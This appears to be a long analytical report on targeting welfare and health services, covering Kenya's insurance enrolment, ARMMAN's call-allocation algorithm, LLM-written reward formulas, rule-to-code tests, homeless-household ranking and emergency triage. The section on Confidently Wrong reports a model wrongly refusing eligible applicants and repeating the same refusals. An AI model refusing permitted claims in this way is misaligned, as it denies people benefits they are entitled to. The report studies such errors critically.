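In November 2026 Ruto told parliament that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered with the authority, but people who register have not necessarily paid. For the period to March 2026, the authority reported 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them in the informal sector, and only 4.78 million active contributors. If employers had paid for all 4.2 million salaried members, fewer than 600,000 informal members were paying, or about one in twenty. Kahenda, in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million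 pay premiums*, gives a similar total for August.

These numbers measure take-up, not how much of the problem comes from the formula. Some households cannot afford a bill that the model set too high. Others might refuse a correct bill because they are healthy or doubt that the hospital will treat them. An authority could estimate the formula's effect by comparing payment rates among households with similar true incomes but different predictions.

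Errors of enrolment arise earlier, when eligible people are left off the list or only partly registered. Kenya's previous subsidy for poor households, which let counties choose the recipients, had many enrolment problems that even a perfect ranking of the country's poor would not have solved. Maritim and colleagues report that counties submitted 1.5 million households and the insurer enrolled 882,291, after removing duplicates, people who already had insurance and entries that did not match civil records. Only 382,000 then completed the fingerprint or similar registration that clinics relied on. (The paper gives this as 48% of those enrolled, but it is 43%.) The insurer often registered the head of a household but not the spouse and children. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?*, a policy brief from the same research, adds that many households did not know they had insurance.

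Universal schemes help show the size of such errors because they have no income test to go wrong. Kidd and Athias suggest that the 8% missing from Bolivia's pension faced other barriers, and that disabled people may be among those most affected. In Mongolia, most of the children not covered came from better-off homes, where parents may not have bothered to apply. A targeted scheme could easily miss more people, since its applicants must also prove they are poor. Estimates by Bah and colleagues imply that incomplete registration accounted for about 13 percentage points of the exclusion error in one Indonesian cash transfer.

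Sometimes a cheap administrative change helps. Hanna and Olken describe an experiment in which Indonesia's government gave village heads the list of people entitled to subsidised rice, and in some villages also posted a card to each of those people. Villages with the cards received 26% more subsidised rice, although the government had not changed the eligibility rule.

Data errors occur when a household is on the register but its answers are wrong or out of date. Pakistan spent $60 million on the survey behind its register and did not begin to update the register for ten years. During the pandemic, Pakistan and Indonesia used their old registers to choose who would get help, although many families had only just become poor. Better weights cannot correct for a job that someone lost after the interview. The Kenyan authority says it tries to fill in answers from other government databases so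 that applicants cannot enter whatever suits them. This could reduce false answers, but any mistake in those databases would then affect the household's bill.

Governments continue to adopt automated scores. In Jordan, according to Lighthouse Reports, an algorithm determines who should receive cash transfers, so a mistake can cost a family the whole payment. Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026) reports on a "Family Score" that the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur developed with the state government of Andhra Pradesh and announced that September. Several AI models together estimate each household's social and economic position from existing government records rather than a new survey.

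The institute found that its models could outperform conventional surveys at this task and would cost the state relatively little. Existing records may well be more recent than a survey from several years ago. But agencies usually judge a poverty score against a survey, so testing whether a score beats surveys requires another benchmark, such as repeated visits to a sample of homes. That sample would also have to include families who rarely appear in government records, since a system that relies on those records may have little or no data on them.

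## Simulations in which language models write the allocation formula

The rules behind these schemes came from people, whether statisticians, officials or villagers. Most of the evidence on rules written by language models comes from simulations, and most of those imitate one programme, the phone service of the Indian charity ARMMAN. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at Harvard, co-wrote all the main papers, so the evidence comes largely from one research group.

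### Whom to call

The charity ARMMAN sends each enrolled woman automated voice messages of one or two minutes, timed to her pregnancy or her baby's age. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but ARMMAN has far too few health workers to call everyone. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm that ARMMAN began using in April 2022 to choose whom to call. More than 350,000 mothers have benefited from it.

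Each week the algorithm classifies a woman as listening if she plays at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not listening otherwise. From her registration details and past listening records, the software predicts how likely she is to listen next week if she gets a call and if she doesn't. The reward function assigns 1 to a woman who listens that week and 0 to one who does not. The algorithm looks for the calls that will produce the largest total reward over time.

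Finding the best plan for thousands of women would take too much computing, so the algorithm uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. Suppose the planner earned a bonus for every woman it didn't call. A woman's index is the bonus at which calling her and not calling her would be worth the same. If health workers can make 210 calls, they call the 210 women with the highest indexes. If later weeks are ignored, a woman whose chance of listening would rise from 40% to 60% with a call has an index of 0.2. Because the index measures how much a call would help rather than how much a woman needs help, it is near zero both for a woman who will listen anyway and for one who won't listen whatever happens.

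A group gets priority through a higher reward. If a week of listening counts as 2 for one group and 1 for everybody else, the indexes in that group double. ARMMAN may want to favour particular groups when it moves into a new region, and somebody then has to express that preference as rewards.

### From a command to a formula

Behari and colleagues tested whether a language model could choose the numbers. Their system, the Decision-Language Model, used Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. It works in five steps:

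1. A user types a command, such as "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution". The prompt adds a list of yes-or-no facts about each woman, including her age group, language, schooling, income bracket and preferred time for calls.
2. The model writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of code.
3. For each candidate, a learning program runs trials in a simulator until it finds a way of allocating calls that earns a high total under that formula.
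4. The simulator produces an outcome table with the share of all listening that came from each age group, income bracket and so on.
5. The model reads the command and the tables and picks the better candidate. That formula goes into the next prompt as an example, and the cycle runs once more.

Behari and colleagues give one such comparison for the command about the oldest women. The first candidate formula gave each week of listening a value of 7 for women over 30 and 3 for everyone else. The second gave it a value of 2.1 for women over 40 and 0.1 for everyone else. The model chose the second, under which women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 32% of the listening, compared with 28% under the first. The command specified a slight preference, but the chosen formula weights a week of listening 21 times as heavily for the favoured women as for everyone else.

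The simulator used seven weeks of anonymised records on 7,668 mothers, about a fifth of whom had received at least one live call. Behari and colleagues tried 16 commands and repeated each test 200 times with samples of 48 women. For every command they also wrote a formula of their own, and they scored the model's formulas against it:

score = (*T* − *T* for random calls) ÷ (*T* for the researchers' formula − *T* for random calls)

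Here *T* is the total value of a set of calls, calculated with the researchers' formula. The score is 0 for random calls and 1 for calls chosen with that formula.

| Command (shortened) | Old rule | First drafts | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest women | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Youngest and oldest women | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Women with little education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Women without their own phone | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
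| Women who work early and late | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Women with technical trouble reaching the phone | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| All 16 commands | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

(The averages in the last row are those Behari and colleagues give in their text. Their full table of commands averages 0.85 and 0.92 for the two kinds of draft, a negligible difference.)

The old rule gives all women equal value whatever the command, but it still scores 0.57. This is because it sends calls to women who respond to them, and some of those women belong to the favoured group. From that baseline, the first drafts closed about 70% of the gap to the researchers' formula, and the revised drafts closed about 84%. Revision significantly improved the score on eight of the 16 commands but lowered it on a few others, including those for the youngest and oldest women.

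### The researchers' answer key

These are good scores, but they measure agreement with the researchers, and the model had some help in agreeing. The sample prompt in the paper contains a worked example about women who are both older and richer. It tells the model that "older" means the 51-to-60 age group, and it gives this formula:

0.1 × listening + 2 × listening × (oldest and richest)

All 16 of the researchers' own formulas have the same form and use the same numbers, 0.1 and 2. A model that copied the example and changed only the group would reproduce the researchers' formula exactly.

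The researchers' formulas are also a strange interpretation of the commands, which specify a slight preference. Each formula makes a week of listening worth 2.1 in the favoured group and 0.1 elsewhere. One of the model's revised formulas for the oldest women made it worth 1.2 for them and 1 for everyone else. Suppose a call would raise a 55-year-old's chance of listening by one percentage point and a 30-year-old's by 20 points. The researchers' formula scores the first call at 2.1 × 0.01 = 0.021 and the second at 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020, so the 55-year-old comes first. The model's formula scores them at 0.012 and 0.20, so the 30-year-old comes first by a wide margin. Most people who had asked for a slight preference would probably want the 30-year-old to come first.

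Yet the revised drafts for this command scored 0.99 on average. Perhaps the printed formula was unusual, but more likely the test is barely sensitive to the difference between a weight of 1.2 and a weight of 21. In two of the three runs the paper prints in detail, women over 50 accounted for none of the listening. If a sample of 48 women includes nobody from the favoured group, changing the weight on that group has no effect on the calls.

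Some of the researchers' other answers are doubtful. Their formula for the bottom 12.5% of the income distribution favours the lowest bracket of earners but gives nothing extra to women with no income. Their formula for women who probably work early in the morning and late at night favours those who want calls between 8:30 and 10:30 a.m. or between 12:30 and 3:30 p.m. A model that picked the evening slot instead could lose marks for a sensible reading.

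### Reading the formula and reading the outcomes

Behari and colleagues also measured what share of the facts in the model's formulas matched their own. For the command about technical trouble, the share was 4% in first drafts and 6% after revision. They had taken technical trouble to mean that a woman's husband or family owned the phone. One first draft favoured women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or wanted evening calls. A revised draft favoured women who used a husband's phone and had registered through one of three kinds of organisation. The average score after revision was still 0.92, and the researchers suggest the model may have used other facts that correlate with theirs.

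Counting matching facts can also mislead. When the command was the much plainer one to favour women without their own phone, only 11% of the facts matched after revision, but the score was 0.97. A formula could favour exactly the same women without using any of the researchers' facts, for example by excluding phone owners.

In another run for the technical command, the model chose a formula that gave every woman 1 point and added 5 for being aged 10 to 20, 4 for being 21 to 30, 3 for speaking Gujarati and 2 for using a family phone. The formula's outcome table was nearly identical to the rejected candidate's, so the model had little basis for choosing between them. The table also recorded no listening by Gujarati speakers, so the 3 points for speaking Gujarati had no visible effect in that sample, though anyone who read the formula would have noticed them immediately. In a city where thousands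 of mothers speak Gujarati, those points could redirect many calls.

A model can also write a formula that favors the wrong group. In the 2024 follow-up by Verma and colleagues, a sample response to a command about young mothers reads "state * agent_feats[7]", which counts listening only by women with feature 7. In that prompt's list, feature 7 is having finished school between the 6th and 9th grades, and the youngest age group is feature 0. (The youngest age group was number 7 in the earlier study's list, which may explain the mistake.) A busy official would probably miss a wrong index in a line of code, but the outcome table would make the mistake much easier to catch, because the schooling group would gain and the youngest women might not.

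### When two priorities conflict

A command may favour two groups at once, such as women with low incomes and older women. The groups compete for the same calls unless the same women belong to both. Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model handled such commands erratically, sometimes choosing a formula that strongly favoured one group and sometimes choosing one that was worse for both groups than another it had already written.

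Their solution was to let the model write the formulas but not choose among them. The model, again Gemini Pro, writes four candidates in each of five rounds, 20 in all. A separate program simulates each candidate and scores it for each group by the percentage improvement over the old rule. It then combines the scores by taking their sum, product or minimum, whichever the user picked in advance. The clinic's formulas used these same operations, but to combine two facts about one person rather than two scores for a whole formula.

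Suppose one candidate scores 30 for low-income women and 2 for older women, while another scores 14 and 12.

| Candidate | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 2) | 32 | 60 | 2 |
| (14, 12) | 26 | 168 | 12 |

The sum picks the first candidate, and the other two methods pick the second. A third candidate with scores of 20 and 9 would win under the product alone. Nothing in the command settles which method to use, but at least the user now makes that choice openly. (The product works only for positive scores, because two losses multiply to a gain.)

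Verma and colleagues prove that the selector tolerates some noise. If every measured score lies between α times the true score and the true score divided by α, then the chosen formula's true combined score is at least α² times that of the best candidate. With α at 0.9, it is at most 19% below the best candidate's score. The guarantee does not cover a poor set of 20 candidates or mistakes about who has a low income. The selector also relies on the model to identify people with low incomes, since it scores each group with a formula that the model wrote for that group alone.

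The main test simulated 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. It used 12 two-group commands and 15 populations. To judge the results, the researchers took "low" and "high" to mean only the lowest or highest bracket. The table gives changes in listening compared with the old rule.

| Who or what chose the formula | Change for the two groups, added together | Change for the group that did worse |
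|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model's first draft) | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| The model, using outcome tables | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Selector, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Selector, product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Selector, minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% |

When the model chose, one of the two groups named in the command usually ended up worse off than it would have been with no command. The selector avoided this on average. Choosing by the minimum, which is meant to protect the group that does worse, gave that group no extra benefit and gave up nearly half the combined gain.

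The definition of the groups mattered even more. When each group covered the three lowest or highest brackets instead of one, every method left the two groups worse off in total than if nothing had been typed. The sum went from a 21.5% gain to a 3.4% loss, and the minimum did best, with a 0.4% loss. The formulas had helped women at the extremes partly at the expense of women just above or below them.

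Having the model rate each candidate from 1 to 5 was quicker than simulation but less reliable. With the sum, the combined gain was 8.7%, but the group that did worse lost 6.5%.

### Changes nobody asked for

Favouring one group also changes who gets calls among people the command did not mention. In one run, a command to favour low-income women reduced listening among highly educated women. The person who wrote the command might have accepted that effect, but would not have known about it without checking.

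Verma and colleagues measured such side effects with the earth mover's distance. To calculate it, they multiplied the share of listening that would have to move between brackets to turn the old distribution into the new one by the distance it would move, using the smallest total possible. If 10% of all listening moved up by two income brackets, for example, the distance would be 0.2. They averaged this distance over every characteristic that the command left out. They then tried to reduce it in two ways, by asking the model to avoid a formula that caused unintended shifts and by having the selector score each candidate on its side effects too.

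| Method | Change for favoured groups | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Model chooses, with a request in words | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Selector chooses | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Selector chooses and scores side effects | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the model in words to limit side effects reduced them by about 9%, which could be chance, and the gain for the favoured groups disappeared. A selector that scored side effects outside the model reduced them by 69% without reducing the favoured groups' gain. The apparent increase in that gain could also be chance. On entirely artificial data, the request in words made side effects slightly worse, while the selector reduced them by 80%.

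Total listening followed a similar pattern. Favouring a group sends some calls to women who gain less from them. When the model chose the formula, the total fell by 6.2%, and asking the model to keep the total high reduced the loss only to 5.7%. When the selector chose, the loss was 5.4%, or 3.9% if it also scored the total.

Both studies tested a 2023 model, so their error rates are out of date. Current models would probably pick the right index from a list far more often, and they may follow a request to limit side effects. But the user would still have to specify how much "slightly" is and which brackets count as low.

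The selector can also use only recorded data. ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion. This protects the women's privacy, but it means a formula could move calls from one caste to another without changing the side-effect score.

### Newer versions of the idea

Later work has tried to make such systems easier to use, cheaper to run and more reliable. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents an application for health workers and demonstrates it in simulation. A worker types a priority, the model searches for a matching formula, and the screen shows how the formula would change outcomes for each demographic group. The worker can then check whether the result is what they meant, which they can judge much better than the model can.

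Xiong and Tambe (2025) argue in *VORTEX* that a model that writes the whole formula may override the programme's purpose. Their system keeps the existing reward and lets the model write only a bonus added to it. After each round the model compares results and adjusts the bonus. In their illustration, one round lowers total reward from 82.4 to 80.7 and raises the favoured group's coverage from 22% to 27.5%.

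Xiong and Tambe prove that, under certain assumptions, the process ends at a compromise where improving on one aim would harm the other. Many very different compromises meet this condition, including some that sacrifice most of the programme's original goal. They consider it an advantage that users don't have to specify a trade-off weight. But the size of the bonus still acts as a weight, and the model now sets it in response to words such as "slightly".

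#### Tuning a small model

The Decision-Language Model needs repeated simulations for every command, and these take longer when a programme serves more women. It also works best with a large commercial model, which a charity with sensitive data may not want to use. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead trained Phi-3 Mini, a small open model that a charity can run itself, to write a good formula on the first attempt.

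The researchers started with 190 commands and used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to help produce 20 candidate formulas for each. They simulated the candidates, drew 50 pairs per command and asked GPT-4o mini which formula in each pair fitted the command better. The small model learned from these 9,500 comparisons to favour the kind of formula that GPT-4o mini preferred. No health workers judged the pairs, because human judgments would have cost too much.

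GPT-4o mini judged each pair ten times and did not always agree with itself. Let *q* be the share of times it preferred the first formula. Ordinary tuning takes *q* as it stands. Kim and colleagues replace it with the least convenient value within

√(ρ × *q* × (1 − *q*))

of *q*, where ρ is a caution setting. With ρ at 0.1, a preference of 70% may shrink to about 56%, while a unanimous one stays at 100%. The small model therefore learns less from pairs on which the judge wavered.

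Kim and colleagues then compared total rewards under the formulas that Behari's team had written. The Decision-Language Model, running on the newer Gemini 2.0, earned 6,073, compared with 5,465 for ordinary tuning and 5,797 for the best cautious version. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training labels, the best result rose to 5,905, so the original labels can't have been very reliable. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, chose the cautious versions' allocations over a reference allocation in 14% to 18% of cases and the Decision-Language Model's in 25%. The small model comes fairly close to the Decision-Language Model on total reward at a fraction of the running cost, but falls considerably short in the judge's comparisons.

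The formulas themselves are more worrying. When the command was to prefer both young and elderly women, ordinary tuning produced a formula that gave every woman 1 point, plus 3 if she was in one of the two youngest age groups or the oldest, 2 if she had little schooling and 1 if her income was low. A middle-aged woman with little schooling and a low income therefore scores 4, the same as a well-educated young woman with a good income. The cautious version dropped income but kept schooling. Kim and colleagues point out that little schooling can be an indirect sign of youth. That would be a reason to use it if ages were missing, but the system had every woman's age group.

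#### Health posts in Ethiopia

Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, apply similar ideas to choosing which health posts to upgrade. Ethiopia's health ministry can afford to upgrade only some of its rural posts, and it wants as many people as possible to live within two hours' walk of an upgraded one. A standard algorithm picks sites one at a time, always choosing the one that brings the most additional people within that distance. Officials also have advice that is hard to express as a formula, such as advice about local health needs or difficult terrain.

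In this system the model does not write a formula. It reads the advice and proposes how many upgrades each district should get, moving at most two per round, and the algorithm then finds the best sites within those districts. Two settings limit how much coverage the advice can cost. Roughly speaking, α is the share of sites that must pass a coverage test, and β is how close each of those must come to the best site available. Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the final plan covers at least

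1 − e^(−α × β)

of what the best possible plan would cover. With both settings at 1, the guarantee is 63%. With α at 0.5 it is 39%, and with α at 0 it is nothing.

Trabelsi and colleagues tested the system on population data from the regions of Afar, Somali and Benishangul Gumuz. Coverage fell as the plans fitted the advice more closely, and higher values of α generally shifted the balance back towards coverage. This limit is useful because a ministry can set α without trusting the model. But in the experiments that compared different kinds of feedback, they set α at 0. They report that all the plans in those experiments met the guarantee, but any plan would have met it at that setting.

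Although the researchers worked with the ministry and Ethiopia's public health institute, the advice came from Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than Ethiopian experts. The model wrote all 20 pieces of advice, with deliberate contradictions, and the function that scored how well each plan followed them. Another Gemini model drew up the plans. The results show that one model can follow another's advice, as measured by a function the advising model wrote. They offer little evidence of how well the system would serve an official with local knowledge, such as which roads flood in the rainy season.

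### What the field trials add

ARMMAN's real programme provides a check on part of the simulations. *Decisions and Deployment* describes a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, in which calls to women chosen by the algorithm reduced the loss of listening by 32% compared with no calls. Calling women in turn reduced it by 5%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit of the calls therefore depends heavily on which women receive them.

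A second trial compared two ways of training the predictions. Researchers assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups, one without calls and two with 300 calls a week for six weeks. For one of the groups that received calls, they had trained the software to predict listening as accurately as possible, and for the other, to produce the best set of calls. Both versions used the same reward function, but the first reduced the loss of listening by 10% and the second by 31%.

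A simulation can easily hide a difference of that size. Behari and colleagues' simulator treats its estimates of how each woman responds to a call as the truth. In the 2024 study, Verma and colleagues considered such estimates too noisy because so few women had received calls. They kept the real data on how women behave without a call and invented effects of calling that depended on age, income and education. A formula that does well in either simulator may do much worse with women whose responses are uncertain.

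Listening is itself a proxy for health, so a later study of 34,453 women looked at what mothers did, such as whether they took iron, folic acid and calcium supplements after the birth. It reported statistically significant improvements in health behaviour, which a simulation of listening could not have established.

All these trials used the old reward of 1 for any woman who listens, so they are evidence for the algorithm but not for the formulas that language models write for it. The stakes were also lower than in most targeting. Every woman still receives the weekly messages and can request a call, whereas a family that a council's rule leaves out gets no grant.

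A field trial of a drafted formula would be worthwhile, preferably with commands in the health workers' own languages, since Behari and colleagues tested only English. The trial could measure whether older women listened more after someone asked for a slight focus on them, but not whether "slightly" meant 1.2 times or 21 times. To find that out, somebody would have to show the health workers the two lists of women and ask which one they had in mind.

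## Tests of language models against existing rules, scores and expert labels

In the ARMMAN simulations, the researchers wrote the correct answers. Other tests compare language models with standards that already existed, such as benefit law, official vulnerability scores and doctors' judgments. These tests differ in how much they leave the model to decide. A detailed benefit rule leaves almost nothing to decide. A request to help households in need doesn't specify how much weight to give each factor, and a request for a yes-or-no decision usually doesn't specify how bad each kind of mistake would be.

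### Turning precise rules into code

From June 2024 to February 2025, the Beeck Center tested language models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, on tasks involving food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid. Two reviewers, who were not experts in the states' policies, scored the answers to the first two tasks below on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Task | Material supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about eligibility | None | Mostly current and specific to the state (4.1–4.3), but incomplete (2.8–3.0) |
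| Summarise the eligibility rules | State policy manuals | Accurate (4.2–5.0), but incomplete (1.7–3.2) |
| Fill in a template with each rule's value | Template, with or without manuals | No income or asset limits correct without manuals, nearly everything correct with them |
| Write a program | An excerpt from Georgia's manual | Partly correct at best |

Most of the weak answers were incomplete. Answers to questions about all the eligibility criteria at once scored 2.0 for completeness, compared with 3.1 for questions about a single criterion. Manuals helped less than one might expect. Some run to more than 1,000 pages, so the software searches for passages that look relevant and gives the model only those. In one case, the model listed being 53 to 59 years old as one of the criteria for SNAP in Georgia, evidently because the search had found a passage about work programmes. In the template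 task, the database lacked the passage on how long Georgia certifies a household for benefits, and the model filled in a wrong value.

The programming task covered only whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. With a short prompt, the model wrote a program that crashed because it used the applicant's school status without ever collecting it. A detailed prompt produced the best program. A step-by-step approach, which the researchers expected to do better still, added errors at each step. In its summary of the policy, the model wrote that people aged 51 to 59 must register, but omitted the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. Its outline of the program then exempted every carer, regardless of whom they cared for. The final program did not run.

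GPT-4o is now an old model, and current models write much better code. The wrong exemptions are a more lasting concern than the crashes, because a program that contains them can still run without crashing.

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compared rules generated from legal text with 95 sets of rules already used in the Omgevingsloket, a Dutch government portal that helps residents and businesses comply with regulations. On average, the generated rules reached the same outcome as the existing ones for only 51% to 53% of the possible inputs. In the best runs, half of the generated rules agreed with the existing ones at least 90% of the time, so results varied by rule and by run. Long sentences and cross-references in the law lowered the quality of the generated rules. Providing a list of the inputs and outputs the rule should have helped most, and a council could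 supply this list from its registration form.

The generated rules were consistently smaller and simpler than the originals. Graus takes this as a sign that models can remove redundancy. That is plausible where the two sets of rules agree, but where they differ, a generated rule may be simpler because the model left out an exception.

An agency could also skip the code and ask a model to apply the written rule to each applicant. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this on 225 scenarios, some based on UK immigration requirements and others on invented rules. The hardest rules had exceptions to their exceptions. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on spacecraft and wrongly refused the other seven. When those seven cases were run ten more times each, the model got all 70 wrong. A revised prompt cut the wrongful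 refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, whose system has a model write the rules and ordinary software apply them. The system's perfect score on the 225 scenarios is unsurprising, since the answer key came from formal versions of the same rules. The 70 identical mistakes are more informative, because an office that checked the model by asking it twice would have seen perfect agreement and might have concluded that the answers were right.

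### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

When Pokharel and colleagues asked models to rank homeless households, the main problem was the opposite one, that the answers kept changing. Their data came from the VI-SPDAT, the point-scoring questionnaires common in North American homelessness services. They had 325 assessments of single adults, 698 of families and 561 of young people, all made in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The method had four steps:

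1. Include each possible pair of households with a probability of 40%. The 698 families form 243,253 pairs, so this leaves about 97,000 comparisons.
2. Show the model both households' answers and ask which should get transitional housing, the more intensive form of support, rather than emergency shelter.
3. Combine the results with an algorithm called Rank Centrality, which works like a person wandering between households who tends to move from the loser of a comparison to the winner. The households where the wanderer spends most time come first, so a win over a strong rival counts for more than a win over a weak one.
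4. Repeat the whole process and compare the two rankings.

Two models each produced two rankings. In the table, 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative number means that items ranked high in one tend to be ranked low in the other.

| Rankings compared | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
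| DeepSeek, first and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Each Llama run and the VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| Each DeepSeek run and the VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Even the best of these run-to-run figures would be a serious concern in practice. Suppose two rankings of the council's 1,000 households agreed at 0.48, and each gave grants to its top 200. If the scores followed bell curves, the two lists would share only about 87 households. At 0.13 they would share about 51, while two random lists would share 40 on average.

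The researchers also found that the answers that best explained each ranking changed from run to run, and that some answers had opposite effects in different runs. Living in a car, for example, moved families in opposite directions in Llama's first and second rankings. Blank answers and refusals to answer also influenced the rankings, although nobody had decided how the models should treat them.

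The models' choices also showed little or no correlation (−0.03 to 0.16) with a second official score, which St. Louis uses to measure medical frailty. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompt, which described services as depending on "household need and available resources" and then asked which household to prioritise. It did not include an instruction to put the most vulnerable first. Favouring households likely to do well in the housing would therefore have been a reasonable interpretation, though this cannot explain why two runs of the same model disagreed.

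Both ranking models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and dated from 2024. The researchers chose them because the households' answers were confidential and had to stay on local computers. Many agencies would face the same constraint, but the results are a poor guide to how well current leading models would perform.

Larger models gave more consistent answers in another part of the study. Eight models, including GPT-4, judged ten published pairs of households ten times each. They usually gave the same answer each time they saw a pair, but favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. Untrained people were similarly inconsistent from pair to pair in an earlier experiment with the same households. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight favoured the lower-risk household. St.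 Louis's policy is to put the most vulnerable first, so an agency that didn't state its principle could have got a model that consistently applied the opposite one.

#### How good was the official score?

A low correlation with the VI-SPDAT is a failure only if the VI-SPDAT is a good standard, and there are reasons to doubt it. Researchers have criticised it for racial bias and for oversimplifying people's needs. Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether each ranking predicted who received intensive housing support. They measured how often a household that received it ranked above one that did not, where a coin toss would be right 50% of the time:

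| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 69% | 53% | 51% |
| Medical frailty score | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Llama, two runs | 62%, 62% | 52%, 54% | 51%, 53% |
| DeepSeek, two runs | 52%, 51% | 51%, 54% | 54%, 51% |

Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT predicted caseworkers' decisions better than the models did, but only 68 of these adults received intensive support, so its lead over Llama may be due to chance. For families and young people, the official scores did about as poorly as the models. Caseworkers' decisions are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on which homes are free. The study therefore gives strong evidence that these small models were unreliable, but much weaker evidence that they were worse than the official score at choosing households.

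#### Two kinds of inconsistency

A follow-up separates two problems that the first study had combined. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used the same St. Louis data and records from a hospital emergency department, again with models of seven or eight billion parameters. A model contradicts itself within a run if it prefers household A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers count these circles and calculate

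consistency = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number).

Thirty households form 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circles, where the model places A above B, B above C, and C above A. A model that produces 112 circles, a tenth of the maximum, scores 0.9. Results can also differ between runs, which the researchers measure by comparing the final rankings.

Llama contradicted itself least on all four datasets. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced the most stable rankings on all four, but contradicted itself most on three of them. This is possible because combining thousands of comparisons can average out a lot of noise.

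More comparisons make the final ranking more stable but do not improve the individual judgments. If models contradicted themselves only over close calls, circles would become rarer as the list grew, because most groups would contain households with clearly different needs. In these data, the share of circles stayed about the same. Pokharel and colleagues point out that neither measure would detect a consistently biased model.

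### Emergency triage without a stated trade-off

A triage system can miss an emergency or send someone to hospital unnecessarily. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, by Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, examines how models balance these two errors without instructions on how to do so. The study used 1,248 patient descriptions and six models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The models estimated the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, decided whether the patient should go to the emergency department.

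The two answers together give a cost ratio. If a model sends nearly everyone to whom it gives a probability above 20% and almost nobody below that, its cost ratio is 4, by the same arithmetic as in the biopsy example. Real decisions don't switch so sharply at one probability, so the researchers fitted a curve showing how the chance of a "yes" rises with the model's own probability. The threshold is the point where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A single ratio generally explained 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

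When the prompt stated no priority, every model treated missed emergencies as worse than unnecessary visits. The size of this difference varied widely between models and changed when the same model used more or less reasoning. An agency that switched models or reduced reasoning to save money could change this trade-off without knowing it.

The ratio describes a model's decisions relative to its own probabilities, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 15% probability of being an emergency, when half of them are. With a threshold of 20%, it would send them all home, even though its ratio of 4 suggests caution.

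#### The tool that missed half the emergencies

The study followed an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool recognised only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. On the same 576 cases, the other models that Yamin and colleagues highlight recognised 94% to 100% of emergencies and raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of other patients.

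Few people would want a tool this cautious about unnecessary visits. It missed about 33 of the 64 emergencies and raised about 51 false alarms among the 512 other cases. A model that combined the worst figures for the other models would have missed about four emergencies and raised about 143 false alarms. Even that model would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

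The 48% is an imprecise estimate for real patients. Each description appeared in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex, so the 64 emergencies seem to come from only four original cases.

Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the tool's poor result to its unstated priorities. The model behind it was reportedly GPT-5-mini, whose probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. When they told that model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary visits. Priorities alone cannot explain this improvement, because sending more patients from the same ranking normally increases unnecessary visits too. The researchers acknowledge that the tool performed worse than the model's probabilities would have allowed, but they could not find out why because that version was no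 longer available and its instructions were secret.

#### Asking for a particular ratio

The researchers then stated seven different cost ratios in ordinary language, from 1:100 to 100:1, and measured the ratio that each model actually followed.

| Model | With reasoning | With little or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed closely | Followed closely |
| GPT-5-mini | Followed closely | Barely changed |
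| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | Followed closely | Barely changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | Moved the right way, but too little | Moved the right way, but too little |

The Claude models fell short mainly at extreme ratios, such as when a missed emergency was supposed to be 100 times as bad. Telling the models which probability threshold to use, instead of the ratio, gave similar results.

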